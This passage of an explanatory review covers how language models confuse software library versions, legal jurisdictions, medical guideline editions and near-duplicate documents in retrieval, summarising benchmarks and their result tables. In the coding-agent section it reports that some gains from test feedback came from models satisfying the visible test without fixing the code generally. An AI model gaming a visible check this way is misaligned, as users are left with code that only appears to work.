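| GPT-5.5 | 85.1 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.0 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.6 | 87.8 | 78.5 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.3 | 87.8 | 78.5 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
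| GPT-4.1 | 70.6 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 71.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.9 | 81.6 | 69.8 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 67.9 | 80.2 | 68.9 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.0 | 79.7 | 67.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 60.3 | 70.5 | 62.3 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 52.6 | 63.3 | 54.7 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

The ranking mostly reflects how well a model knows these libraries in general. Changing the weights of the two penalties, even to zero, barely affected the order of the models. The newest model in the table, GPT-5.5, dates from April 2026, so the scores don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

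### Does naming the version help?

Describing the missing function (L0 to L1) raised accuracy by 10–20 points. Naming the version as well (L1 to L2) did not measurably improve accuracy in any model family. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the models are "version-oblivious", meaning they respond to the version label but lack the separate knowledge of each version needed to respond correctly.

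That conclusion is somewhat broader than the test supports. Stable functions outnumbered evolving ones by about five to one in this task, and a version label can't help with a function that never changes. In a separate check of evolving PyTorch functions, the label still changed accuracy by only −0.1 to 1.6 points in the three models tested. But L1 and L2 require only the name of a function, and models rarely chose a name from the wrong version in the first place (about 1% of the time or less for most of them). The surrounding code may also have indicated the version already. Models mix up versions more often when choosing parameters, but every prompt about parameters named the version, so the benchmark can't show whether naming it helps there.

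When Wang and colleagues told models which version of each library to use, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 6–49% to 32–52%. This doesn't contradict the previous result, because most of the failures without specified versions came from version numbers that would not install. Supplying an installable version prevents those failures even if the model doesn't adapt its code. GPT-5.4 had few installation failures to begin with, and its pass rate didn't improve (48.6% before, 46.7% after).

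In Signature Recall, which asks models to list an API's parameters, generally 6–14% of the parameters listed were anachronistic when the API's parameters had changed. The rate for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was about 4–6%. When models completed real code at L3, the rate was below 3% for every model. Cipollone and colleagues suggest that models leave out less certain parameters when writing ordinary code but include them when asked for the full list. Most users ask for working code, not a list of parameters, so the rate below 3% is probably closer to what they encounter.

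In Signature Recall, unknown parameters outnumbered anachronistic ones for every model and every library. Some of the unknown parameters may be valid, since a Python function can accept parameters that its signature doesn't list. Even so, the counts don't fit well with the paper's conclusion that the errors come from version confusion rather than fabrication. They fit better with its appendix, which describes version confusion as a secondary failure.

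Models score lower on newer versions of evolving APIs, while their scores on stable APIs stay flat from the oldest release to the latest. For GPT-5.1 on PyTorch, the gap between the two grew from 7.5 points on the oldest release to 24.8 on the newest. The gap also widens for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose knowledge cutoffs are later than every version in the benchmark, so the cutoff doesn't explain it. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the widening gap to how much code for each version existed by the time of training. If so, the same imbalance makes models choose old versions by default and write worse code for new ones when a user names them.

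These results come from models answering without extended reasoning. When the researchers repeated the PyTorch tests with reasoning on for three models, scores rose, but the gap still widened at about the same rate. For GPT-5.1, the gap grew from 5.2 to 21.7 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it grew from 4.7 to 10.9 points, compared with 5.6 to 11.5 without reasoning. With reasoning on, naming the version added 1.7 to 2.8 points on evolving functions. Extended reasoning can't supply a fact about version 2.3 that the model never stored separately.

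Cipollone and colleagues acknowledge the models may have been trained on some of the test code, but argue that memorised answers would have given similar scores across versions. The main results cover three scientific Python libraries. A smaller check on Django, Transformers and aiohttp, which have shorter histories in the data, showed the same effect. The benchmark leaves out variants that exist side by side, such as dialects of the database language SQL, and doesn't test complete coding agents.

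### Can coding agents find out for themselves?

A *coding agent* runs a language model in a loop in which it can edit files and execute commands. It can read the required version in the project's files, inspect the installed package, and run the code to see whether it works, so it doesn't have to rely on memory. One could therefore argue that benchmarks without tools measure a problem that coding agents have already solved in practice.

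Running code helps. When Misra and colleagues let models see the result of a test and try again, success on the hidden tests rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, from 48.5% to 63.4% for GPT-4.1. Success on the test the models could see rose even more, so part of that gain came from satisfying that test rather than fixing the code in general. An agent that calls `log_ndtr` on PyTorch 1.9 will get an error immediately. If it instead computes the probability and takes its logarithm, the result can be minus infinity, but a test will reveal this only if it uses a value as extreme as −10.

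Cipollone and colleagues reply that an agent writes hundreds of calls in a single pass and looks something up only when it detects a gap in its knowledge. If it misses an API change, it writes the familiar call, and if that call still runs, no error prompts it to check. As evidence, they report giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 of the PyTorch prompts, each of which named the version, and it never used the tool. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the prompt told the model to output only the missing code, and searching the web is a roundabout way to check one function. An agent working in a project has more freedom and better sources.

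In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two coding agents 60 programming tasks, such as setting up a project for heavy numerical computation. One agent was Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and the other was OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The tasks didn't mention any library, and each agent did every task three times. Among the runs that added the expected library, Opus declared a version other than the latest in 29% and DeepSeek in 39%.

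The averages combine opposite results. Neither agent ever declared an outdated version for npm or PyPI, the main package collections for JavaScript and Python, but both did so in all 30 runs for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated steps such as tests. Package managers for JavaScript and Python look up the latest release when an agent adds a library, whereas GitHub Actions has no equivalent command and the agents typed a version from memory, such as `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was v7.0.1. Both agents could have checked for the latest release, but neither did. This result supports the argument about unnoticed gaps better than the web-search test does, and with a much more recent model.

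A more careful model makes this error less often, but still makes it. For Maven, a build tool for Java, Opus consulted the central package index in 24 of 30 runs and declared an outdated version in 6. DeepSeek consulted it in only 14 and declared an outdated version in 19. Looking up the version didn't always help. DeepSeek twice used a search service whose index was out of date, and in another run it saw the latest release of a database connector but chose a much older one "for predictability".

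An outdated version can be the right choice. The tasks had no existing project to fit, but Sharma and colleagues note that the agents still sometimes chose an older release on purpose because something else required it. Their remedy is a program that checks every library an agent declares and blocks any version that isn't the latest. With it, 93% of the outdated Opus runs and 96% of the outdated DeepSeek runs ended up using the latest release. Always choosing the latest version is a sensible default for new projects, but it would be wrong for a project that has to stay on PyTorch 1.9.

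*Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to automate the lookup for existing projects. Its system, CrossCoder, reads the required versions from the project's files, obtains each library's source code at that version and adds the relevant parts to the model's input. The lookup therefore doesn't depend on the model recognizing that a library has changed. The paper reports that, on 316 tasks run with both older and newer library versions installed, CrossCoder coped with the changes better than a system that retrieves documentation.

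In an ordinary chat window, the assistant can read a project file or inspect a package only if the user supplies it, and it gets no feedback about an error unless the user reports it.

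## Laws, public services and medical guidelines

Researchers can't check legal and medical answers by running them, as they can with code, so they have to read each reply and work out which country or guideline it fits. As with software, some tests show which variant a model chooses when the request doesn't name one, and others show whether it can follow one that the request names.

### An audit of prompts that name no country

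To test how models choose a country, Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short phrases about public rules, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Patient rights and informed consent rules", each in English and Chinese. They sent every phrase to seven models, four from American developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B).

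They also varied the system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places ahead of the user's message. In one condition, they used no system prompt. In a "helpful" condition, they told the model to answer "directly and concisely", and in a "forced" condition, they told it to give only one answer, its "single best response". They collected 2,520 replies in total.

An annotator fluent in both languages, who couldn't see which model had written a reply, gave each one a label:

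- *US*, *China* or *Other*: the reply relies on one jurisdiction, which it either names or reveals through particular laws, institutions or terms.
- *Multiple*: the reply names two or more jurisdictions and doesn't settle on one.
- *Generic*: the reply stays with general principles, and the annotator can't infer a jurisdiction.
- *None*: the model refuses or goes off topic, which was rare.

A second bilingual coder relabelled 150 of the replies and agreed with the first on 125 of them. The table gives the percentage of replies with each label.

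| System prompt | Developers | Language | US | China | Other | Multiple | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | American | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| None added | American | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| None added | Chinese | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| None added | Chinese | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| Helpful | American | English | 30.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
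| Helpful | American | Chinese | 1.2 | 44.6 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 46.2 |
| Helpful | Chinese | English | 18.9 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 26.7 | 52.2 |
| Helpful | Chinese | Chinese | 1.7 | 46.1 | 0.6 | 11.7 | 40.0 |
| Forced | American | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Forced | American | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| Forced | Chinese | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Forced | Chinese | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

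With no added prompt, about 72% of English replies across all seven models were generic or covered several countries, as were about 48% of Chinese replies. When a model did pick a country, the choice usually followed the language. The American developers' models relied on US rules in 29.2% of their English replies and on China's rules in 42.9% of their Chinese replies.

When the prompt required the models to choose a jurisdiction, 74.5% of all English replies relied on US rules and 53.3% of all Chinese replies relied on China's. More than a third of the Chinese replies still stayed generic. These figures don't measure how often the models choose a jurisdiction in ordinary use.

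Asking for concise answers had no such effect. In the helpful condition, the share of replies that relied on a single jurisdiction rose only slightly for the American developers' models (37.1% to 38.3%) and fell for the Chinese developers' models (44.4% to 34.7%). A company that requires its assistant to give a single answer is therefore probably pushing it to pick a country, but asking for brevity doesn't necessarily do so.

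To measure the effect of language, Wang and Suresh calculated two gaps for each group of models under each system prompt:

China gap = p(China | Chinese input) − p(China | English input)

US gap = p(US | English input) − p(US | Chinese input)

Here p(China | Chinese input) is the share of replies to Chinese input that rely on China's rules, and the other terms follow the same pattern. A gap of zero would mean language made no difference. For the American developers' models with no added prompt, the China gap is 42.9 − 0.4 = 42.5 percentage points. The 12 gaps ranged from 15.0 to 75.6 points. The estimates are rough because there are so few models (the 95% interval for the 42.5-point gap is 17.1 to 65.0), but none of the 12 intervals includes zero.

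The labels don't show how many replies chose a jurisdiction without saying so, because a reply that only mentions the IRS is labeled US, just like one that opens with "In the United States". *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of answers to information-seeking queries, does make this distinction. Under its scoring rule, a reply that defaults to US law still passes if it prominently says the information is specific to the US.

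A reply labelled generic can still apply only in certain places without saying so. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives an invented example in which a tenant's landlord won't repair the heating, and the model replies that the tenant generally has 30 days to file a housing claim. The reply names no place, statute or court. An annotator couldn't infer a country from it and might well call it generic, but a 30-day deadline can only be right in some places. The paper prefers a reply explaining that the deadline depends on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and the forum.

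The prompts were also short and artificial. "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" reads like the title of an encyclopedia article, so a general survey is a natural reply. Models might pick a country more often when a worker asks how much notice an employer must give, because the worker wants one rule.

Wang and Suresh cite only reports from practice as evidence of harm, such as a Canadian business magazine's account of accountants correcting AI tax guidance that applied US rules to Canadian taxpayers. They also make no claim about what causes the pattern. It could come from the training text, human feedback, the translation of the prompts or hidden instructions that a provider adds for each market, and their study design can't distinguish between these causes.

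### Input language as a cue to country

The pattern appeared in all seven models under all three system prompts, so the developer's country doesn't explain it. When forced to give one answer in English, models from Chinese developers relied on US rules more often than models from American developers (81.1% against 69.6%). In Chinese, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 never relied on US rules.

Someone who writes in Chinese is more likely to live in China than someone who writes in English. But language is a misleading cue for immigrants, international students and others who live under one country's rules and write in another country's language.

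Wang and Suresh wrote the Chinese prompts in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and one prompt uses the mainland's legal term for administrative reconsideration. A model that answered with mainland rules may have been responding to the script and vocabulary as well as the language. The same questions in traditional characters might have produced a different split of answers.

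Tests in more languages give a less tidy picture. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, put 44 questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?" to 32 models in 12 languages without naming a place. Annotators had collected the correct answers for 49 places where people speak those languages. For the 11 languages other than English, the researchers defined

US bias = share of replies that include the US answer − share of local answers that happen to match it

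The subtraction matters because some countries share an answer with the US. For example, the legal drinking age in Indonesia is also 21, according to the dataset. On average, 50% of replies included the US answer. Such coincidences would explain 26%, so the bias was 0.24. It ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

Much of that excess comes from replies that gave a correct local answer and added the American one (17.5% of replies), which isn't silent variant confusion. When asked in Korean for "my international phone code", for example, one model answered that it depends on the location and listed the codes for Korea, the US and Japan. A Korean reader can use that branched answer. The worse cases were replies that gave the American answer in place of any local one (6.5%) and replies that favoured an answer valid in the US and in some, but not all, of the places where people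 speak the language (8.7%). A model asked in French when "the constitution" was signed gave the date of the US Constitution. One asked in Spanish for the emergency number gave 911, which works in Mexico but is not Spain's number.

The same caution applies to the finding that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, increases US bias. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that tuned models listed more answers per question than the untuned versions. This increase correlated almost perfectly (0.95) with the increase in US bias. Some of the measured bias is therefore a side effect of covering several countries, which is often right when the question doesn't name one.

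Even when a model adapts its answer to the language of the question, it still has to choose among the countries that use that language. French is an official language in 29 countries. Models gave the answers for France more often than the dataset would predict, and those for Haiti, Congo and Mali less often. In English, they favoured the US over Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. Models generally favoured countries with more speakers, though population explained less than half of the variation.

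### Jurisdictions inside jurisdictions

In an early test at the Open University in Britain, from 2024, Ryan and Hardie put six legal questions to Microsoft Bing, Google Bard and two versions of ChatGPT. The questions covered family, employment, consumer and housing law, and were of the kind their free law clinic receives. The first answers were often based on American law, and often this was neither stated nor obvious. For most of the questions, the researchers had to ask a follow-up question about whether any English law covered the problem. Their account, *We asked ChatGPT for legal advice*, gives no exact rates, and all four systems are long out of date.

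Naming the right jurisdiction can be hard. In the United Kingdom, as Ryan and Hardie explain, the law on many everyday matters differs between England and Wales, Scotland, and Northern Ireland. England and Wales share a divorce law but have different laws on renting a home. A tenant in Cardiff who asks for "English law" will therefore get the wrong rules, although the same description would have been good enough for a question about divorce.

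A jurisdiction can contain smaller ones with their own rules, and how specific an answer must be depends on the question. A reader in Britain who sees "Under UK law" at the start of an answer about renting may reasonably assume the answer applies to them. The phrase rules out American law, but England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland each have their own rules on renting. A legal assistant that asks for the user's location before answering has the same problem if it accepts "the UK" as a reply.

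Some of the chatbots' replies were also out of date and described the divorce law that applied before April 2022. To check such an answer, a reader in Leeds needs to know that it is about England and Wales and which year's law it describes.

Coding replies by country misses cases where a reply names the user's country correctly but gives the rules for a different part of it. Wang and Suresh's scheme counts a reply about the UK or the US as relying on a single jurisdiction, although much of US law varies by state.

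### Tests that name the jurisdiction

Most legal benchmarks tell the model which law to apply. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) instead asked three leading models from late 2024 to identify a law that applied and summarise it. They took 100 legal problems from Reddit posts, removed every sign of location, and asked about each problem as if it had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. They named cities so that the models could take local ordinances into account. Two lawyers then compared the summaries with the text of the laws.

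Error rates varied significantly by place. In one Sydney case, about a defendant who flees before trial, the model cited a section that instead covers offenders whose parole or similar order has been revoked. Curran and colleagues also found that an answer was less likely to be wrong if the model gave it every time they asked. That check makes sense only once the place is known, because a model that always defaults to the same place also gives identical answers.

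Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) test in *CROSSLEX* whether models can keep several legal systems apart. They wrote 385 sets of facts that could arise anywhere, such as a 16-year-old buying a paid online membership, and worked out the legal result in China, California and Germany. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent.

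In the easiest task, the model must give the result for one named jurisdiction. In another, it must choose the correct set of results for all three jurisdictions from several complete sets. In the hardest, it must match each jurisdiction to a result from a pool of possible results. The table gives the percentage of questions that the four closed models answered correctly.

| Model | One jurisdiction | Choose a complete set | Match each result |
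|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 |

Yang and colleagues interpret the drop in the last column as a failure to tie each conclusion to the right legal system. That may explain part of the drop, but the scores for individual jurisdictions raise doubts. If they cover the same questions as the overall score, GPT-5.6 got all three jurisdictions wrong on at least 42% of them. A model that had only swapped Germany and California would still have been right about China. The researchers also kept a question only if three other models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had agreed on the answer. Their successors are unlikely to know so much less about law, so the task's format may have contributed to the low scores.

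Legal research products show a similar weakness. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three such products with ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 questions about US law. Fourteen of the questions required the law of more than one jurisdiction. Scores on these averaged 14 points lower than on the rest, and only ChatGPT did equally well on both. The sample is small, and one of the 14 questions required a survey of all 50 states, which every participant struggled with.

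These tests, like the benchmarks that name a library version, cannot show which variant a model assumes when the user doesn't name one. Even Vals AI's questions came with instructions such as "Search federal case law", because some of the products require a filter.

The Vals AI study accidentally gave the wrong jurisdiction in the instructions for one question. Three of the four products identified the error and answered under the correct law, as did the lawyers. One question is limited evidence, but the result suggests that systems can sometimes infer the jurisdiction from a question's substance.

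### Medical guidelines from different countries

Medical societies publish guidelines on tests and treatments, and these sometimes conflict between countries. For a suspected stroke, for example, American protocols favour a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French ones emphasise early MRI. Researchers often suggest that language models default to American practice because American sources dominate medical writing in English. Few studies have measured this default directly, and evidence that it exists would not establish its cause.

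For *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 fictional cases in which an American guideline on brain or spine imaging conflicted with a French, British, Canadian or European one. They asked three models which scan to order, without naming a guideline or a country. OpenAI's o3, the French model Mistral Large and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 each followed the American guideline in 27 of the 30 cases.

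Asking in French made little difference. The models still chose the American option in 24 to 26 cases. In Wang and Suresh's audit, changing the language usually changed which country the answer applied to. The reason for the contrast isn't clear, because the two studies used different languages, models and kinds of question. One possible explanation is that text about a country's taxes is mostly in its own language, while medical writing in French often draws on American research.

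The models may also have used American guidelines because they lacked enough knowledge of the others. When the researchers named the guideline to follow, the models were right in 77–87% of cases for American guidelines but only 30–37% for the others. Asking which country the doctor was in would therefore have helped little by itself. Attaching the guideline as a PDF raised accuracy on the non-American ones to 80–90%, and turning on web search raised it to 50–80%, depending on the model.

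The researchers deliberately chose cases where guidelines conflict, in a specialty where that happens often, and used models from early 2025, so their results don't mean that 90% of medical answers follow American practice. The results show which guideline each reply matched, but not whether the reply named it.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, November 2026), a much larger study, tested whether models can follow regional guidance. It compared the US and International editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians. Wherever their recommendations differed, a model wrote a patient case with a correct answer for each edition, which gave 731 pairs. Seven Gemini models followed the US recommendations more often than the International ones, by 11.1 percentage points on average.

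The paper also suggests that models trained mostly on American text "may default to US conventions". The 11.1-point difference doesn't confirm this, because every prompt in the test named the region. It shows that the models follow American guidance better when told which guidance to use. The study is also limited because a Gemini model did the grading and the International edition draws partly on American guidelines.

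In the study's International cases, models sometimes used British terms, such as NHS pathways and the emergency number 999, while still applying criteria more typical of American practice. This is worrying because a British doctor would take those terms as a sign that the answer had been adapted for Britain.

Supplying the right edition raised scores on the International cases by 18.9 points and cut the gap between regions to 5.4. Supplying the other region's edition lowered scores below those the models got with no document. Retrieval can therefore make the problem worse if the system fetches the American guideline for a patient in Manchester.

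### Medical guidelines that a newer version has replaced

Medical guidelines also have successive versions, like software libraries. A programmer may have good reason to stay on an old release, but a doctor treating a patient today nearly always wants the latest guideline, so a model that gives the doctor last year's recommendation is usually just out of date.

Older studies found that models were slow to reflect revised medical guidelines. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 on five hepatitis B cases a few days after the World Health Organization replaced its 2015 guideline in 2024. Seven physicians judged the recommendations 51% consistent with the new guideline, and 91% consistent once the model had access to it. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, only some of the chatbots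 tested between April 2024 and March 2025 gave answers that reflected guidelines from 2023. Over that period, Gemini changed its answer in seven of 12 cases, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four, but not every change brought the answer closer to the guidelines.

The problem persists in newer models. Bergamaschi and colleagues built 630 cases from American guidance that *BMJ Best Practice* revised between December 2025 and September 2026. Without documents, the seven Gemini models followed the new recommendations in 70.9% of cases on average and frequently followed the old ones instead. Web search raised that average by 4.6 percentage points, and giving the models the revised guideline raised it by 15.0.

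Users sometimes want an old version of a guideline, for instance to judge whether a treatment was reasonable when the doctor gave it. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions that name a guideline and its year. Each offers the current recommendation, an older one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". When the question named the current guideline's year, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the older one 15.1%.

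The researchers then changed the year so that the older recommendation became correct. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level, depending on the model. Based on the results from the original questions, it would have fallen to between about 17% and 51% if the models had ignored the year. Naming the year therefore seems to have had only a small effect, much as naming a PyTorch version did little to help models choose the right function.

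Models are also poor at identifying the source of a recommendation. For *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 32,155 recommendations from nine countries and regions and two international bodies, and wrote a conversation between a doctor and a patient around each. Eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025 recognised the recommendation in 71–90% of the conversations but could name the guideline it came from in only 4–30%. When the researchers cut the conversation off before the recommendation and had the model continue as the doctor, its advice matched the guideline 22–63% of the time.

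A recommendation that an AI assistant introduces with "according to the 2024 British guideline" may come from a different country or an earlier year.

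## Devices, product catalogues and versioned documents

As the medical tests showed, retrieval helps only if the system fetches the right document. That is hard when a collection holds nearly identical documents, such as manuals for successive software releases or amended versions of a law. An online shop that sells one product in several sizes has a similar problem.

### Why search mixes up near-copies

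Most retrieval systems first cut documents into short passages. An *embedding model* turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system converts the user's question in the same way and fetches the passages whose vectors are closest to it. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the passage's vector p:

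similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Two releases' pages on the same function may differ by only a few words, and the version number barely changes either page's vector, so the two vectors are nearly identical. In an example from Stuhlmann and colleagues, a question about a Node.js method scored 0.92 against passages from two different versions, although the passages gave contradictory answers.

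In their PyTorch case, they searched the pages on `torch.nn.Transformer` for seven versions, 2.0 to 2.6, with a question about the default value of `bias` in version 2.0. The 2.0 page came last, rather than tying with the others, because it is the only one that doesn't mention `bias` and so resembles the question least. When a question asks about a feature that a version lacks, ordinary search is least likely to return the page that would show this.

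A different embedding model might not help much. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 of them on a retrieval task that depended on numerical details and found an average accuracy of 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. The model that Stuhlmann and colleagues used, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, scored between 0.51 and 0.55 in every condition. The paper attributes this to training that rewards models for capturing the overall meaning of a sentence or paragraph, so they overlook small details such as numbers. This evidence is indirect, because the task tested numbers in general, not version numbers.

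Versions of a legal text can be even more alike. One part of the Localism Act 2011 fills about 105 kilobytes in its November 2012 version, and the enacted text of the May 2022 version differs in only one place, where a later Welsh Act removed a sub-paragraph. That pair is unusually similar. In the median pair of successive versions that Stuhlmann and colleagues collected, 21.4% of the lines differed, partly because they kept at most four versions of each part, often years apart. In 12 of the 259 pairs, the enacted text was identical, so choosing the wrong version would do no harm.

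### Filtering by version

VersionRAG, the system that Stuhlmann and colleagues built, stores the version as a separate label instead of relying on the text to convey it. It prepares a collection in four steps:

1. It reads each document's title and version from the file name or header. If neither gives the version, a language model extracts it from the text.
2. It groups the versions of each document and puts them in order.
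3. It cuts the documents into passages and stores each passage's vector with the document's name and version.
4. It works out what changed from one version to the next, using release notes or a line-by-line comparison, and stores a short description of each change with the two version numbers.

A language model first identifies the type of question and which document and version it names. If the question names a version, the database considers only passages labelled with that version and ranks them by similarity. This is a *hard filter*, because it excludes passages from other versions however similar they are. For a question about the `dim_feedforward` setting in PyTorch 2.5, six other pages contain the same list of parameters, and only the filter excludes them.

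The stored changes are for questions that no single document answers. One such question is when TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's software for running language models, gained a feature called NVFP4 KV Cache. The documentation describes the feature from version 1.2.0rc6 onward, but no page identifies rc6 as the version that introduced it. A passage from rc6 proves that the feature exists in that version, but doesn't prove that rc5 lacked it. When the researchers removed the stored changes, about 88% of the system's failures on software change questions were confident wrong answers rather than admissions that it couldn't tell.

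They tested the system on two sets of questions. The software set has 869 questions about 882 document versions, and the legal set has 547 questions about 355 dated versions of parts of five amended UK Acts, including the Equality Act 2010 and the Data Protection Act 2018. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions and reference answers, and GPT-5.4 marked the system's answers. Two annotators checked 120 of the reference answers and found two wrong and two partly right.

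The table shows the percentage of correct answers as a range across the four language models tested. GraphRAG links the people, things and concepts in a collection, and TG-RAG adds dates to such links.

| System | Software | Amended UK Acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 34.3–57.6 | 20.7–26.0 |
| GraphRAG | 24.1–39.0 | not tested |
| TG-RAG | 34.0–52.1 | 13.2–32.2 |
| VersionRAG without stored changes | 78.8–87.4 | 64.5–70.4 |
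| Full VersionRAG | 84.2–94.4 | 67.6–74.8 |

GPT-5.4-mini achieved the top score of 94.4%. The gap between ordinary retrieval and VersionRAG overstates how often ordinary retrieval confuses versions, because half of the software questions ask which versions exist or what changed between them. Searching for similar passages answers such questions poorly even if it never mixes up two versions. Only 143 of the 869 questions ask about the content of a named version, and for 31 of those the correct reply is that no information is available.

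More elaborate indexes that didn't record versions properly scored far below VersionRAG. GraphRAG did worse than ordinary retrieval with all four models, although building its index took at least 22 times as many tokens as the collection contains. On the software questions, TG-RAG scored 2 to 12 points higher than ordinary retrieval with three of the four models. Its index of the software documents held 732 dates but only five versions, because its code rejects most version numbers as invalid dates. The researchers ran both systems with their standard settings, so adapting them to this task might improve their results.

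A much simpler system, with the same query parser and label filters but no graph, did nearly as well as the version graph. With GPT-5.4-mini, the only model tested this way, it scored 85.5%, compared with 86.1% for the graph without stored changes, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gain therefore comes from labelling the passages and filtering on the labels, which a developer can do in an ordinary database. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) takes the same approach with five annual editions of US federal criminal law and sentencing guidelines, storing the year with each passage so that a search can be limited to one edition.

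Storing the changes had little effect on accuracy for questions about content, but substantially improved it for questions about what had changed. With GPT-5.4-mini, it raised accuracy on those questions from 83% to 97% when a changelog stated the change and from 59% to 86% when the system had to infer it by comparing versions.

Those inferred changes depend on a complete archive. When the researchers kept only 26% of the versions, the share of answers that named the right version fell from 82.2% to 19.6%. They point out that most of the other answers still named the correct boundary between the versions left in the archive. But such an answer can mislead a programmer. If an archive of Python manuals skips from 3.10 to 3.13, the system will date a feature added in 3.11 to 3.13, and someone who has 3.12 will conclude they don't have it.

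### When the question names no version

Silent variant confusion starts with a request that doesn't specify a version, so a version filter has nothing to filter on. If such a request is a general question about content, VersionRAG searches every version of the document, and similarity ranking decides which versions reach the language model, as in ordinary retrieval. The model can see each passage's version label, but Stuhlmann and colleagues describe no step in which the system asks the user for a version or has to name one in its answer.

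Their test can't show how much this matters. A third of the software questions (289) name no version, but Claude wrote each of them from the text of a single version, and the researchers did not check whether the answer holds for other versions. Some answers probably do, such as the one about a Go counter that causes an error if it goes below zero. When an answer varies between versions, the system gets the mark for matching the one Claude happened to read. The annotators who checked the reference answers found one such case.

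The parser does at least recognise these questions. Depending on the language model, it mistook between none and seven of the 289 for questions about a specific version. When the version field is empty, a developer could have the system ask the user which version they mean or name the version in its answer. The stored changes might help the system check whether the versions differ on that point, so that it doesn't ask needlessly.

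Stuhlmann and colleagues also recommend showing users the source document and version of every retrieved passage. They propose this as a safeguard against errors in general, but it would also let users see when an assistant has defaulted to one version without saying so. The labels are less useful if the answer blends passages from five versions.

A request for "the latest version" is easier, because a system can look it up in an ordered list. VersionRAG sorts version numbers by their parts, so that 2.10 comes after 2.4, and correctly answered 93–99% of questions about which versions exist. A support assistant that generates the number as ordinary text can get it wrong. In DevelopSense's *Just the Facts, Please*, a software tester describes asking Zoom's virtual agent for the current version and getting one that was "a whole version family behind", although Zoom's support pages listed the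 right one. This is a single anecdote, and the error is more an out-of-date answer than a confusion between variants.

### Variants in a shop catalogue

Retrieval is optional if all the variants fit into the model's input. Hu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RPTune*, looked at 56 shops on the e-commerce platform Shopify and found that 92.9% of their catalogues would fit within a million tokens. They then tested language models on the catalogues of seven small shops, with 100 invented customer requests for each shop. For each request, the model had to pick the single best product variant, such as a particular shade or pack size.

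With the full catalogue in its input, Gemini 3.7 Flash chose the reference variant 36.8% of the time. The best retrieval system, which passed along only the ten closest matches, reached 27.8%. Shoppers often set numerical conditions such as a maximum price, and *NumColBERT* (2026) cites evidence that embedding-based search handles such conditions poorly. The results don't closely fit another possible explanation, that near-copies crowd the right variant out of the top ten. Two of the shops list about four variants per product, but retrieval with Google's embedding model cut accuracy from 30.4% to 12.9% at one, which sells eyewear, and raised it slightly at the other, which sells custom gear.

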